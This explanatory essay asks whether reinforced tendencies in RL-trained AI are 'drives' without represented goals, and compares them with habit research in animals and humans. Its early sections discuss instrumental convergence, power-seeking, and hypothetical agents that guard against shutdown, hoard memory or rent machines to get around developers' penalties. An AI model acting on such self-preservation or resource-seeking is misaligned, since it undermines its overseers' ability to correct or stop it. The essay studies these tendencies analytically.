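# Can a Reinforced Behavioral Tendency Be a Drive Without a Represented Goal?

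## What is the dispute about?

Reinforcement learning trains artificial intelligence (AI) systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score called reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that whatever it did before a high score becomes more likely. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play board games and video games, to control robots, and more recently to turn language models, the systems behind chatbots, into agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. A system trained this way has many dispositions that no engineer wrote down. Each is a reinforced tendency, meaning a disposition to act in a certain way that grew stronger because reward followed that behavior in training.

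People disagree about whether a tendency counts as a "drive" when nothing inside the system represents the end that the tendency serves. Since at least 2008, writers on AI risk have argued that advanced systems will protect themselves and accumulate resources, and some of them call these tendencies "drives". Such tendencies would help with almost any task, because a system that gathers spare resources or avoids interruption will often finish more of its work. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary and partly about what a system will do in situations that its training never covered. A system that only responds to a familiar cue will not act when the cue is missing, while a system that aims at an end can look for another way to reach it.

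### How reward changes a system

Training adjusts the system's policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes an observation, such as a camera image or a page of text, and outputs a probability for each available action. The system picks an action according to those probabilities, observes what happens, and repeats the process.

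One common family of training algorithms then applies the same rule to every action that the system took:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the step size, and $G$ for the total reward that came after the action. $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave action $a$ in situation $s$, and the factor with the triangle is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. The update moves the weights toward repeating the action, by an amount proportional to the reward that followed. Practical versions first subtract an average score from $G$, so actions that did worse than usual become less probable.

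For example, suppose a robot's policy has one weight, $\theta$, and one choice, left or right at a junction, and the robot turns left with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. When $\theta$ is 0, it turns left half the time. If it turns left and receives a reward of 1, then with a step size of 1 the rule raises $\theta$ by 0.5, which raises the probability of a left turn to about 62%. A second left turn with the same reward raises it to about 71%.

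Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The policy need not observe it, and the robot will go on turning left if engineers switch off the scoring after training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) likewise argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that in this kind of training, reward updates the policy but does not thereby become a goal of the system in the way that maximizing expected utility is a goal of a classical rational agent. Reward could still become a goal. Language models process a great deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and if reasoning about the grader produced the action that scored well, the update rule strengthens that reasoning too. But this depends on what the network was computing when it produced the action, and does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning.

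The same holds for every other aim a system might have. In a large network, the rule strengthens whatever internal computations led to the action. One network may turn left because it detected a yellow line on the floor, another because it predicted that the left-hand aisle leads to the packing bench. Both make the same turn and earn the same reward, but training strengthens the line detector in the first and the prediction in the second. Most of the difficulty in the dispute arises because we cannot tell the two cases apart from scores alone.

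### The argument from goals

The older reason to expect AI to protect itself and gather resources is instrumental convergence, which has little to do with training. The thesis is that some subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, serve almost any final goal. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) gave an early version in *The basic AI drives*, where he used "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

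Omohundro's usual illustration is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot has a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, that counts only games won against good players. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose it expects to win 100 more games if it stays on, there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will unplug it tonight, and guarding the socket would prevent this but take the time of one game. Doing nothing is worth 90 expected wins and guarding the socket is worth 99, so the robot guards the socket without being motivated by a fear of death.

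The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis in general form. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The system has a final goal, an outcome that it acts to bring about for its own sake, and this goal extends some way into the future. *This is the step that assumes a system with goals.*
2. For a wide range of such goals and situations, a few intermediate conditions raise the chance of success. The system is still running later on, it still has the same goal, and it has more resources to work with.
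3. The system therefore has an instrumental reason to secure those conditions, even if it places no value on them for their own sake.
4. The more intelligent the system, the more likely it is to recognize such reasons and to act on them.
5. So intelligent systems with very different final goals will probably protect themselves and acquire resources.

The argument does not establish step 1. Bostrom opens his discussion of self-preservation by supposing that an agent has a final goal. Omohundro attributes the drives to sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", but he begins his derivation with systems that seek goals. His later one-sentence version, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), begins "If your goal is to play good chess". This condition is easy to miss because a chess robot obviously has a goal, but it is less obvious that a neural network trained through millions of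 weight updates has one.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom states together. The first is that certain things would make an agent's goals more likely to be realized, for many goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad notes that many writers get from the first claim to the second by assuming that the agents are well described as having goals and optimizing for them, often as maximizers of expected utility. He thinks this assumption may not be obviously true, but he sets the point aside and presses a different objection, about agents with several goals at once.

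Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which handles the assumption differently. They work with simplified environments made of states and the moves between them, and define a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead move from a state to whichever of two others has the higher reward and stay there, that state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

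That is good support for step 2, but weaker evidence about what a trained network will do. An optimal policy is one that earns the most reward available, and a table listing one action for each situation could be optimal without containing anything that represents a goal. So the theorem doesn't need step 1, but it assumes optimality instead, and training on a finite set of tasks does not guarantee optimal behavior elsewhere. Turner and colleagues write that they expect later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

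### The route through reinforcement

A system could also come to gather resources without reasoning that they are a means to some end. Suppose an agent is trained on thousands of different computer tasks. Many of them fail if the program runs out of memory, so on those tasks, runs in which the agent happens to reserve extra memory at the start score slightly better. Each such run shifts the weights slightly toward reserving memory. These shifts add up across many tasks, whereas a trick that helps with only one task is reinforced only on that task. By the end of training, the agent may reserve extra memory on a new job that doesn't need it.

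In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) briefly argue that because many real-world tasks require acquiring resources, training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They compare this to how humans evolved a desire for social approval, which was correlated with reproductive success in the ancestral environment. By their definition, a policy plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes.

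Reinforcement across many tasks need not give a system a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the view that it instead produces competing heuristics, or rules of thumb, each active in its own contexts. They do not find this view reassuring, and they point out that it does not follow from the training method. The update rule describes how the policy changes but not how the network produces its actions, so a network could come to plan even though nobody built planning into it. Repeated reinforcement might therefore install a goal of having resources, or only a collection of resource-gathering responses.

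If a system protects itself because survival serves its goal, it should stop doing so when survival no longer serves that goal. In an example Ngo and colleagues take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent to fetch coffee has reason to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. A directly reinforced tendency has no such endpoint. It depends on its usual cue, so it may appear where it serves no purpose and be absent where it would be useful.

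People have mostly argued informally about how strongly training favors such tendencies. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the AI safety organization Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait of a model more common. Even if we knew that a trait was spreading and why, we would still need to find out what inside the model produces it.

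### Three robots and a charger

Suppose a warehouse uses a robot to carry boxes from the shelves to a packing bench. In training, it earned one point for every box it delivered, over routes of different lengths, with light and heavy loads, and in empty and crowded aisles. It earned nothing for charging its battery. But a robot that runs out of power delivers nothing more that day, and the training rule credits each action with all the reward that comes after it. When the battery was low, a trip to the charger might be followed by sixty more deliveries, compared with three if the robot kept working. So the trips became more frequent, and by the end of training the robot reliably went to its charger when the battery ran low. What happens inside the robot when it does this?

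The robot might be a *light robot*. A green light hangs above the charger, and the robot can see it from every aisle of the training warehouse. When the battery gauge is low and the light is in view, the network outputs movements toward the light. Nothing in the network represents a charger, or the fact that docking there fills the battery.

The robot might be a *patchwork robot*, with hundreds of overlapping learned responses. Near the loading dock it follows a painted line. If a pallet blocks the aisle, it backs out and takes the next turning. In a corner it does not recognize, it moves along the wall until a landmark triggers another response. When one response fails, a second usually takes over, and together the responses can bring the robot to the charger from anywhere in the building, sometimes by a path it never took in training. But no part of the network represents a full battery,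 and none of the responses depends on a prediction that the battery will fill.

Or it might be a *target robot*, which stores "battery full" as a target. It predicts where each available movement would lead, compares the results with the target, and takes the movement predicted to reach it. If it has an accurate picture of the building, it doesn't need to have practiced a particular route.

All three robots behave the same way in the training warehouse. An engineer who had only the logs (battery at 15%, robot turns, robot docks) could not tell which robot had produced them. The training algorithm could not distinguish the robots either, because it scored only deliveries.

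Each robot illustrates one candidate for what a drive requires. The light robot has a *habit*, a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. The patchwork robot shows *flexible pursuit*, meaning that it reaches the same end from many starting points and around obstacles, including by means it did not use in training. The target robot has a *represented goal*, an internal state that stands for an end and that the robot uses to choose actions by whether they would bring that end about. Real networks may well mix the three, with a habit in one part of the building and something closer to a represented goal in another.

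None of these robots works quite like Omohundro's chess player. A warehouse robot that did would store "boxes delivered" as its goal and work out each time that charging helps it deliver boxes. The target robot aims directly at a full battery because training reinforced that aim, and it might keep charging when there are no boxes left to deliver. So a reinforced tendency can involve a represented goal without the means-end reasoning that the classic argument describes.

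The dispute is about two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether the word "drive" applies to all three robots, only those that can get around an obstacle, or only the one with a target. The second is which of the robots the argument about risk requires. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument starts with a system that has a goal, and the target robot fits that description most easily. It is a separate question whether a far more capable patchwork robot, or even a light robot with enough lights to follow, would be just as dangerous.

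## Does the word "drive" imply a goal?

Psychologists took the word "drive" from mechanics. Young and Brown, in *Drives*, trace it to Robert Woodworth, who brought it into American psychology in 1918 by comparing animals with machines, where the drive is the energy that makes the machine go. That energy isn't directed at a goal. But other psychologists soon wrote of hunger, thirst and sex drives, which are hard to describe without mentioning food, water and mates. The word kept its associations with both energy and goals, and writers on AI inherited them.

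### Hull's engine

The learning theory that the psychologist Clark Hull published in 1943 contains a drive with no goal in it. In Hull's theory, animals learn by forming habits. When relief from a need such as hunger follows a response, the link between the situation and the response grows stronger, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Drive is a separate quantity, a general level of arousal to which every need contributes. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, give the basic formula:

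$$E = H \times D$$

$H$ is the strength of the habit that links a situation to a response, $D$ is the animal's current drive, and $E$, which Hull called reaction potential, is how strongly the animal tends to make that response now. Hull's *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949) multiplies $H$ and $D$ by three more factors, which are the intensity of the stimulus, the size of the reward and the delay before it. In Hull's theory, a response occurs only if its potential exceeds a threshold, and when several incompatible responses exceed it, the animal makes the one with the highest potential.

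Suppose a rat has a habit of pressing a lever, with a strength of 0.6, and a weaker habit of pulling a chain, with a strength of 0.3. Each action's potential is its habit strength multiplied by drive, and the rat acts only when a potential exceeds 2. Shortly after a meal, drive is 3, so the lever has a potential of 1.8 and the chain 0.9, and the rat does neither. After a day without food, drive is 8, the potentials are 4.8 and 2.4, and the rat presses the lever. More hunger would raise both potentials but could never reverse their order, because drive multiplies both habits equally, so habit alone determines which action the rat takes. If the experimenter changed the setup so that only the chain delivered food, a hungrier rat would at first press the useless lever more strongly.

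The formula also doesn't specify which need supplied the drive. A rat that learned to press the lever when hungry should therefore press it when thirsty, even though the lever has never produced water. Burton and Balleine report that early experiments partly supported this prediction. Water deprivation, and even mild electric shocks, could sustain or strengthen responses that animals had learned when short of food, but only up to a point, after which the effect collapsed.

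Hull could explain some of this specificity without giving the animal a goal. In his theory, each need also produces its own internal stimulus, which strengthens only the responses relevant to that need. A dry mouth could then be part of the cue for drinking, just as the low battery reading is part of the cue for the light robot in the warehouse. Other psychologists thought these stimuli could explain the behavior on their own. Young and Brown cite William Estes and Robert Bolles, who in 1958 questioned whether psychology needed a general drive.

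Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, defended the idea of a general drive, calling it "an energizer, but not a guide; an engine but not a steering gear". He identified it with an arousal system in the brain stem, which keeps the rest of the brain responsive but carries no specific message. If he was right, a drive can be a physical cause of behavior without representing anything.

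Some psychologists of this period did include a goal in their definition of drive. Carl Warden defined drive as persisting goal-oriented behavior and measured it by how often a rat would cross an electrified grille to reach food, water or a mate. His definition concerns only behavior, so by his definition a rat that keeps crossing has a drive whether or not it anticipates the food. William McDougall had a more demanding view, and in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* he complained that animal psychologists had begun to study drives without explicitly recognizing that a drive is an active striving toward a goal.

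### When "drive" only renames the behavior

Ethologists, who study animal behavior, found a different problem with the word. Beer (1964), in *Ethology*, reviews Robert Hinde's objections to Konrad Lorenz's theory that a special energy for each instinctive behavior builds up inside the animal until a stimulus releases it. If a single quantity controlled a behavior, its frequency, intensity and speed should rise and fall together, but Hinde found that they often correlated rather weakly. He also needed several processes to explain how chaffinches gradually stop mobbing, or harassing, a predator that keeps appearing. Some of these processes lasted seconds and others weeks, and some strengthened the response.

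Hinde's other objection was that a model can match the behavior so closely that it explains nothing. If we say that a gull flees because it has a strong fleeing drive, and our only evidence for the drive is that the gull keeps fleeing, we have just described the behavior twice. Ethologists had tried to avoid this circularity by replacing "drive" with "tendency", which meant only how likely an animal was to do something in a given situation, judging by what it had done before. Tendencies in this sense are good for making predictions, but Beer shows how easily people return to circular explanations. A study of terns defined the birds' tendencies to approach and leave the nest by how probable each action was, and then used those same tendencies to explain the probabilities.

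Calling a tendency reinforced adds some information, because it means the tendency has a history of reward. That history explains how the tendency arose, but it doesn't identify what now produces the behavior. Saying that a robot charges because it has a drive to charge adds nothing to what its logs show until someone specifies a cue, a set of overlapping responses or a stored target as the cause.

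Beer warns that when natural selection favors a set of responses because together they achieve some end, a single mechanism need not control them. In his own work on gulls, different measures of the tendency to incubate eggs could contradict one another. The warning also applies to trained systems. Training might separately reinforce an AI agent's tendencies to reserve spare memory, keep backup copies of its files and put off being shut down, because each helps it finish tasks. In that case, developers who removed one tendency should not expect the others to disappear, even though an observer could easily call the set a drive for self-preservation.

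### Aims without awareness

In philosophy, the word "drive" usually does imply an aim. The main source for this usage is Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought people were largely ignorant of their own drives. Katsafanas's *Value, Affect, Drive* defends an interpretation of Nietzsche in which a drive is a lasting disposition that shapes what a person notices, feels and thinks about. Its aim is a characteristic kind of activity, and its objects are whatever gives that activity an outlet. An aggressive drive aims at aggressive activity, and its object might be a rival, a punching bag or a video game. Reaching an object quiets the drive only for a while.

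A system can represent an aim without being aware of it. The target robot stores "battery full" and uses it to choose movements, and it could do this without any awareness. So even if we are ignorant of our drives, as Nietzsche claims, something in us may still represent their aims.

John Richardson's reading of Nietzsche, which Katsafanas discusses at length, comes closer to settling what a drive requires. For Richardson, a drive is a disposition that was selected for a certain result and is "plastic", meaning that it reaches that result by different routes in different circumstances. Hunger may lead someone to hunt, pick up a fork or walk into a shop. This plasticity is very nearly flexible pursuit. Training favored the light robot's disposition for its result, but the robot has no second route when the light is out of view. The patchwork robot has many routes, so it seems to qualify, though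 no state inside it represents a full battery.

Some interpreters require less of a drive than Richardson does, and Katsafanas (2013) argues in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* that they require too little. If any firmly established disposition is a drive, then someone who always scratches their head when thinking has a head-scratching drive. Others treat drives as small agents inside the person, with perspectives of their own. Katsafanas objects that this explains a person's agency by assuming several more agents. Nietzsche's texts may not settle the question, since *Against Nietzsche's Theory of the Drives* (2015) argues that his accounts of drives are inconsistent. But Richardson's definition is useful whether or not Nietzsche held it, because it excludes habits like head-scratching without treating drives as agents.

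### Tendency or subgoal?

In AI writing, the word has shifted between these senses. Omohundro's 2008 definition of drives as tendencies sounds as undemanding as the ethologists' usage. But he starts from goal-seeking systems and argues that those that improve themselves will be driven to clarify their goals and write them down as utility functions. So he expects the drives to produce represented goals, at least in that precise form.

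By 2013, Omohundro was calling the drives "instrumental subgoals", which a rational system develops to maximize expected utility. In the next sentence he again called them tendencies and compared them to human and animal drives. Both descriptions fit the chess robot he had in mind, because a system that reasons from its goals will tend to do whatever its subgoals require. A system such as the light robot, however, has the tendency without a subgoal.

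Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because he thought it suggested an inner tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He pointed out that nobody would normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them helps with many human goals. He wrote of instrumental goals and reasons instead, which removes the suggestion of an urge but makes the assumption of a goal explicit.

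Two wiki entries that cite Omohundro differ on whether a basic AI drive must be a goal or motivation. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* defines one as a goal or motivation that most intelligences will have or converge to. The EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* defines it as a tendency that virtually any AI system is expected to have by default unless its designers counteract it. A widespread habit of reserving memory could therefore be a basic drive under the EA Forum's definition, but under the LessWrong Wiki's it would also need to be a goal or motivation.

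Another argument for AI drives doesn't start from goals. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich examine the claim by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection will give AI systems instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Selection in this argument acts on a population of systems, which companies copy, alter and discard, while reinforcement adjusts the weights of a single network. Hendrycks relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems competing in a market would meet all three. An instinct that arose this way would not need to include a representation of its purpose.

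Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development can meet these minimal conditions without being much like evolution in the wild. Engineers make large deliberate changes, borrow features from rival systems, and use some foresight in choosing what to keep. They argue that a better comparison is domestication, in which breeders can select for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that selection could favor dangerous traits if AI systems "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

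This reply is strongest for traits that developers can see. A breeder notices an aggressive dog, but a developer comparing two agents by their scores may keep the one that hoards memory without noticing the hoarding. Foresight helps only if developers look for the right trait, and Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against assuming that the risks are negligible. The dispute is about which dispositions selection will produce, so neither side needs to settle whether an instinct without a represented goal should be called a "drive".

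### Dropping the word

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is merely verbal. Both sides stop using the contested word, restate their claims without it, and see whether they still disagree.

Suppose two engineers know that a warehouse robot is the light robot. One says it has a drive to charge, and the other denies it. Both agree that the robot heads for the green light when its battery is low and would stop doing so if the bulb failed. They expect the same behavior in every situation, so they disagree only about how to use the word "drive".

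Usually, though, nobody knows what is inside the system. Someone who says that a trained agent has a drive to acquire resources might then mean any of these:

- In situations like those where gathering resources helped in training, the agent will probably gather them.
- The agent will also gather resources in unfamiliar situations, and will find another way when its usual method fails.
- The agent gathers resources because it predicts that they will help to bring about an end that it represents.

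Training logs can support the first claim but leave the other two open. The claims also differ on what it would take to counteract the tendency. Suppose developers penalize an agent whenever it reserves extra memory, until it stops. If the behavior was a habit, the penalty may well have ended it, at least in similar situations. If the agent represents an end that more memory would serve, it still has a reason to get some, perhaps by renting another machine. Readers of both wikis could say that the developers had "counteracted" a drive, but they would be wrong about the second agent.

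There is also disagreement about which systems will have the tendency, and choosing a different word would not settle it. The argument from goals predicts the tendency even where training never rewarded it. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, seeks money to buy chess books and hire tutors, even if it was never rewarded for earning money. The argument from reinforcement predicts that the tendency will follow the training tasks, so an agent never trained on a task where spare memory mattered should not hoard memory.

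The word "goal" can cause the same trouble. Warden would have called the patchwork robot's behavior goal-oriented because it persists until the robot reaches the charger, while someone who reserves "goal" for an internal target would not. If both know how the robot works, they again differ only in usage. But if the label leads someone to expect that the robot will find a charger in a building it has never entered, that prediction may be wrong.

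## When is a reinforced tendency only a habit?

The light robot's behavior is a habit because it would keep heading for the green light even if the charger beneath it were dead. A rat that presses a lever for food looks more purposeful, but it might press only because the lever is there and pressing it has produced food before. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used two experimental tests to tell whether such behavior is purposeful or habitual.

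### Two criteria for goal-directed action

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for calling an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of how it leads to its outcome, which an experimenter can test by changing whether the action produces the outcome. The animal must also want the outcome when it chooses, which an experimenter can test by changing what the outcome is worth to the animal.

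Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate a 1990 argument that connects these criteria to belief and desire. They hold that we may explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the two combine rationally to produce it. In the rat's case, the belief is that pressing the lever produces food, and the desire is for the food. If the rat presses less when pressing stops producing food, and also when the food loses its appeal, its behavior follows from what it believes and wants.

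The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can confirm or refute a claim about beliefs. Heyes and Dickinson agree, since a rat that keeps pressing may lack the belief or the desire, or the experimenter may have manipulated the wrong thing. But they still want a test that some behavior can fail, because otherwise people could ascribe beliefs to a sunflower that turns toward the light.

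Passing the test does not require much sophistication. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) argues from similar experiments that an animal can act for a purpose without being aware of its reasons as reasons. A rat can press a lever to get sugar without considering why pressing it makes sense.

### Poisoning the reward

The better-known test is outcome devaluation, which has three stages:

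1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats the same pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After this it avoids the pellets. Some experimenters instead let the rat eat pellets until it is full.
3. The rat returns to the lever, and the experimenters count its presses while the lever delivers nothing.

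The lever must deliver nothing in the last stage because a poisoned pellet after each press would teach the rat directly that pressing now has a bad result. Without pellets, the rat can learn to press less only by combining what it learned at the lever with what it learned about the food elsewhere.

Illness might also make a rat less active in general. To control for this, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another regardless of what they did. They then paired one of the foods with illness. Rats that had become averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free food, although both groups had been ill.

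The test also works when an outcome becomes more valuable. Dolan and Dayan describe experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either plain water or a sodium solution. When experimenters later deprived the rats of salt, those that had earned the sodium solution pressed more, even though the lever now delivered nothing. They had evidently learned that the solution was salty before saltiness mattered to them.

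In 1982 Adams reported that these results depended on how long the rats had trained. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less if their sugar pellets had been paired with illness. After 500, they pressed about as often as rats whose pellets were still good. Psychologists concluded that with enough practice, an action that an animal first performs for its outcome can become a habit.

Extended training doesn't always have this effect. Three years later, Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, describe a classic experiment of this kind, in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. Even after extensive training, the rats worked less for whichever food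 the experimenters had paired with a toxin.

Dickinson suggested in 1985 that the type of training matters more than the amount in forming habits. A well-practiced rat with a single lever presses at a steady rate, so it rarely experiences what happens when it presses less, and it may lose track of the connection between pressing and food. A rat that moves between two actions keeps experiencing that connection. If Dickinson is right, the number of rewards is a poor predictor of when a reinforced tendency will become a habit, because that depends more on whether the animal can still learn what its action does.

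### Stored and computed values

Reinforcement learning theory offers a way to make the distinction precise. A model-free chooser stores a single number for each action, its value, and updates it after each reward:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[r - Q(a)]$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the stored value of action $a$, $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, and $\alpha$ sets how far the value moves toward that reward. A model-based chooser stores its predictions about what each action leads to, and works out the action's value when it needs to choose:

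$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

$P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ produces outcome $o$, and $V(o)$ is what that outcome is worth now.

Suppose a pellet is worth 8 to a hungry rat, grooming is always worth 1, and the rat either presses the lever or grooms, whichever has the higher value. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the model-free rat's value for pressing climbs from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, and levels off at 8. The model-based rat also values pressing at 8, because it predicts that each press will bring a pellet. So both rats press the lever.

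The experimenters then make the pellets worthless before either rat presses the lever again. The model-free rat's stored value for pressing is therefore still 8, so it presses when it returns. The model-based rat still predicts a pellet, but the pellet is now worth 0, so it computes 0 for pressing and grooms instead. The difference in behavior comes entirely from how the rats choose.

The model-free rat will not press forever. Each unrewarded press halves the stored value of pressing, so three presses lower it from 8 to 1, the same as grooming. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, this would take about 20 presses. Because the missing pellets would lower the value of pressing even without devaluation, experimenters compare the rat with one whose pellets are still good. A difference between the two rats then reflects the devaluation.

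Dolan and Dayan place habits near the model-free end of a spectrum and goal-directed actions near the model-based end. Model-free choice is quick and needs little computation, while model-based choice requires a search through possible futures but adapts at once when an outcome's value changes.

### Breaking the link

A contingency change leaves the outcome as valuable as before but makes the action useless for getting it. If food starts to arrive just as often whether or not the rat presses, a goal-directed rat should press less. Unlike devaluation, this test requires new experience, because the rat has to discover that food now comes without pressing. A model-free rat would also press less eventually, as the stored value of not pressing rose, so the test depends on how quickly behavior changes.

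Heyes and Dickinson use a harsher version, called an omission schedule, in which the response cancels the reward. A pigeon had learned that a small visual signal predicted food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The signal stopped predicting food, so the pecking died away. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching brings food, because it occasionally gets some. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon resumed pecking because food had arrived when it did not peck, which a belief that pecking produces food cannot explain.

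In the first of three preregistered experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025), 50 students pressed keys for coins over three days. In training, a press earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, a press still earned coins 60% of the time, but each second without a press earned them 90% of the time, so students could expect more rewards if they stopped pressing.

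Each student had practiced one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in only 6. If practice creates habits, the first response should have been harder to drop. But the heavily practiced response fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second, and the other fell from 0.88 to 0.36. The data were about seven times more likely if extra practice made no difference than if it did. The two later experiments also found no effect of extra practice. However, participants differed widely in how well they noticed that the rule had changed, and a person who doesn't notice will keep pressing even without a habit.

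### Does persistence prove a habit?

The same complication affects the animal experiments. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that researchers usually infer a habit when a devalued group and a control group don't differ. But this can happen for many reasons. The animals may be confused or forgetful, or they may know what an action produces and what that outcome is worth but fail to combine the two, which Balleine and Dezfouli call a faulty goal-directed controller. Failing a contingency test doesn't establish a habit either, because conditioned reflexes, such as the pigeon's pecking at a signal for food, are also insensitive to what the response achieves. Unlike habits, those reflexes often weaken when the outcome loses value.

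Sometimes the animal hasn't yet learned that the outcome's value has changed. Heyes and Dickinson cite experiments in which rats trained while hungry later worked for sugar water while thirsty. The shift to thirst changed their behavior only if they had previously tasted the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, a rat can seem indifferent to an outcome's value when it doesn't know what the outcome is worth to it in its new state.

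Butterfill gives a similar example with illness. A rat that has become averse to sugar solution, but has not had any since falling ill, at first presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes it. The rat stops pressing once it gets some solution and finds that it dislikes the taste. Butterfill's explanation is that the rat had been pressing for something it still wanted. An experimenter who saw only the first few minutes could easily mistake the pressing for a habit.

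Experiments on the brain provide better evidence for habits. Dolan and Dayan report that damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, leaves rats sensitive to devaluation even after extended training. Damage to the neighboring dorsomedial striatum makes rats behave habitually much earlier. Confusion alone would not explain the first result, since brain damage is unlikely to make a rat less confused. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that habits run so quickly that they can finish before the animal has evaluated the outcome, and that removing them leaves time for evaluation. Whether or not they are right, the overtrained rats seem to have been using a distinct process, not just failing to plan.

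### Overtraining people

The main human evidence that practice produces habits came from a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits in this way and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 2 practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told participants that it could no longer shock them. On average, responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74%, against 2% for the other wrist, and the extra practice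 made no significant difference. A second experiment used an unpleasant noise and up to 96 practice trials per signal, with a similar result. The other three were a coin-earning task and two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

Later teams that repeated the snack experiment also found that extra training had no effect, but they explained it differently. Most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had eaten to excess, even after a single day's practice. The teams concluded that the task produced habits so quickly that further training could not strengthen them.

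In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) thought the participants might still want the snack, since nobody had to eat what they earned during the test and some may have planned to eat it later. So the team replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that added equally to a cash payment. After training 55 people for one day and 52 for three days, the team told them that one of the two, such as gold, would now reduce their payment.

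This time 71 of the 107 participants clearly cut back on the response that now cost them money, and many of the other 36 cut back somewhat. Of the 52 participants who trained for three days, 40 clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one day. More practice was associated with less habitual behavior, perhaps because practiced participants understood the task better. Participants who didn't adjust also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. The correlation between how well devaluation had worked and how much behavior changed was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalyzed data from two of the earlier studies and found smaller correlations of 0.20 and 0.28.

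These correlations are modest, but together with the smaller number of people who persisted, they make it hard to read persistence in the snack experiments as habit. Eder and Dignath had already argued that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake persistence for habit. In an experiment they describe, people learned that certain symbols went with red or yellow lemonade, and the symbols later prompted them to press the key for the matching drink. The experimenters then made one lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink their earnings after each round, its symbol stopped prompting them. When they could take the drinks away in bottles, the prompting stopped at first but returned in the second round.

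People can form habits in experiments, however. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes training through a game-like phone app, in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged users, who had more practice and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. This makes it hard to say how much reward it takes to produce a habit, even in one species doing one task.

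### Habits inside plans

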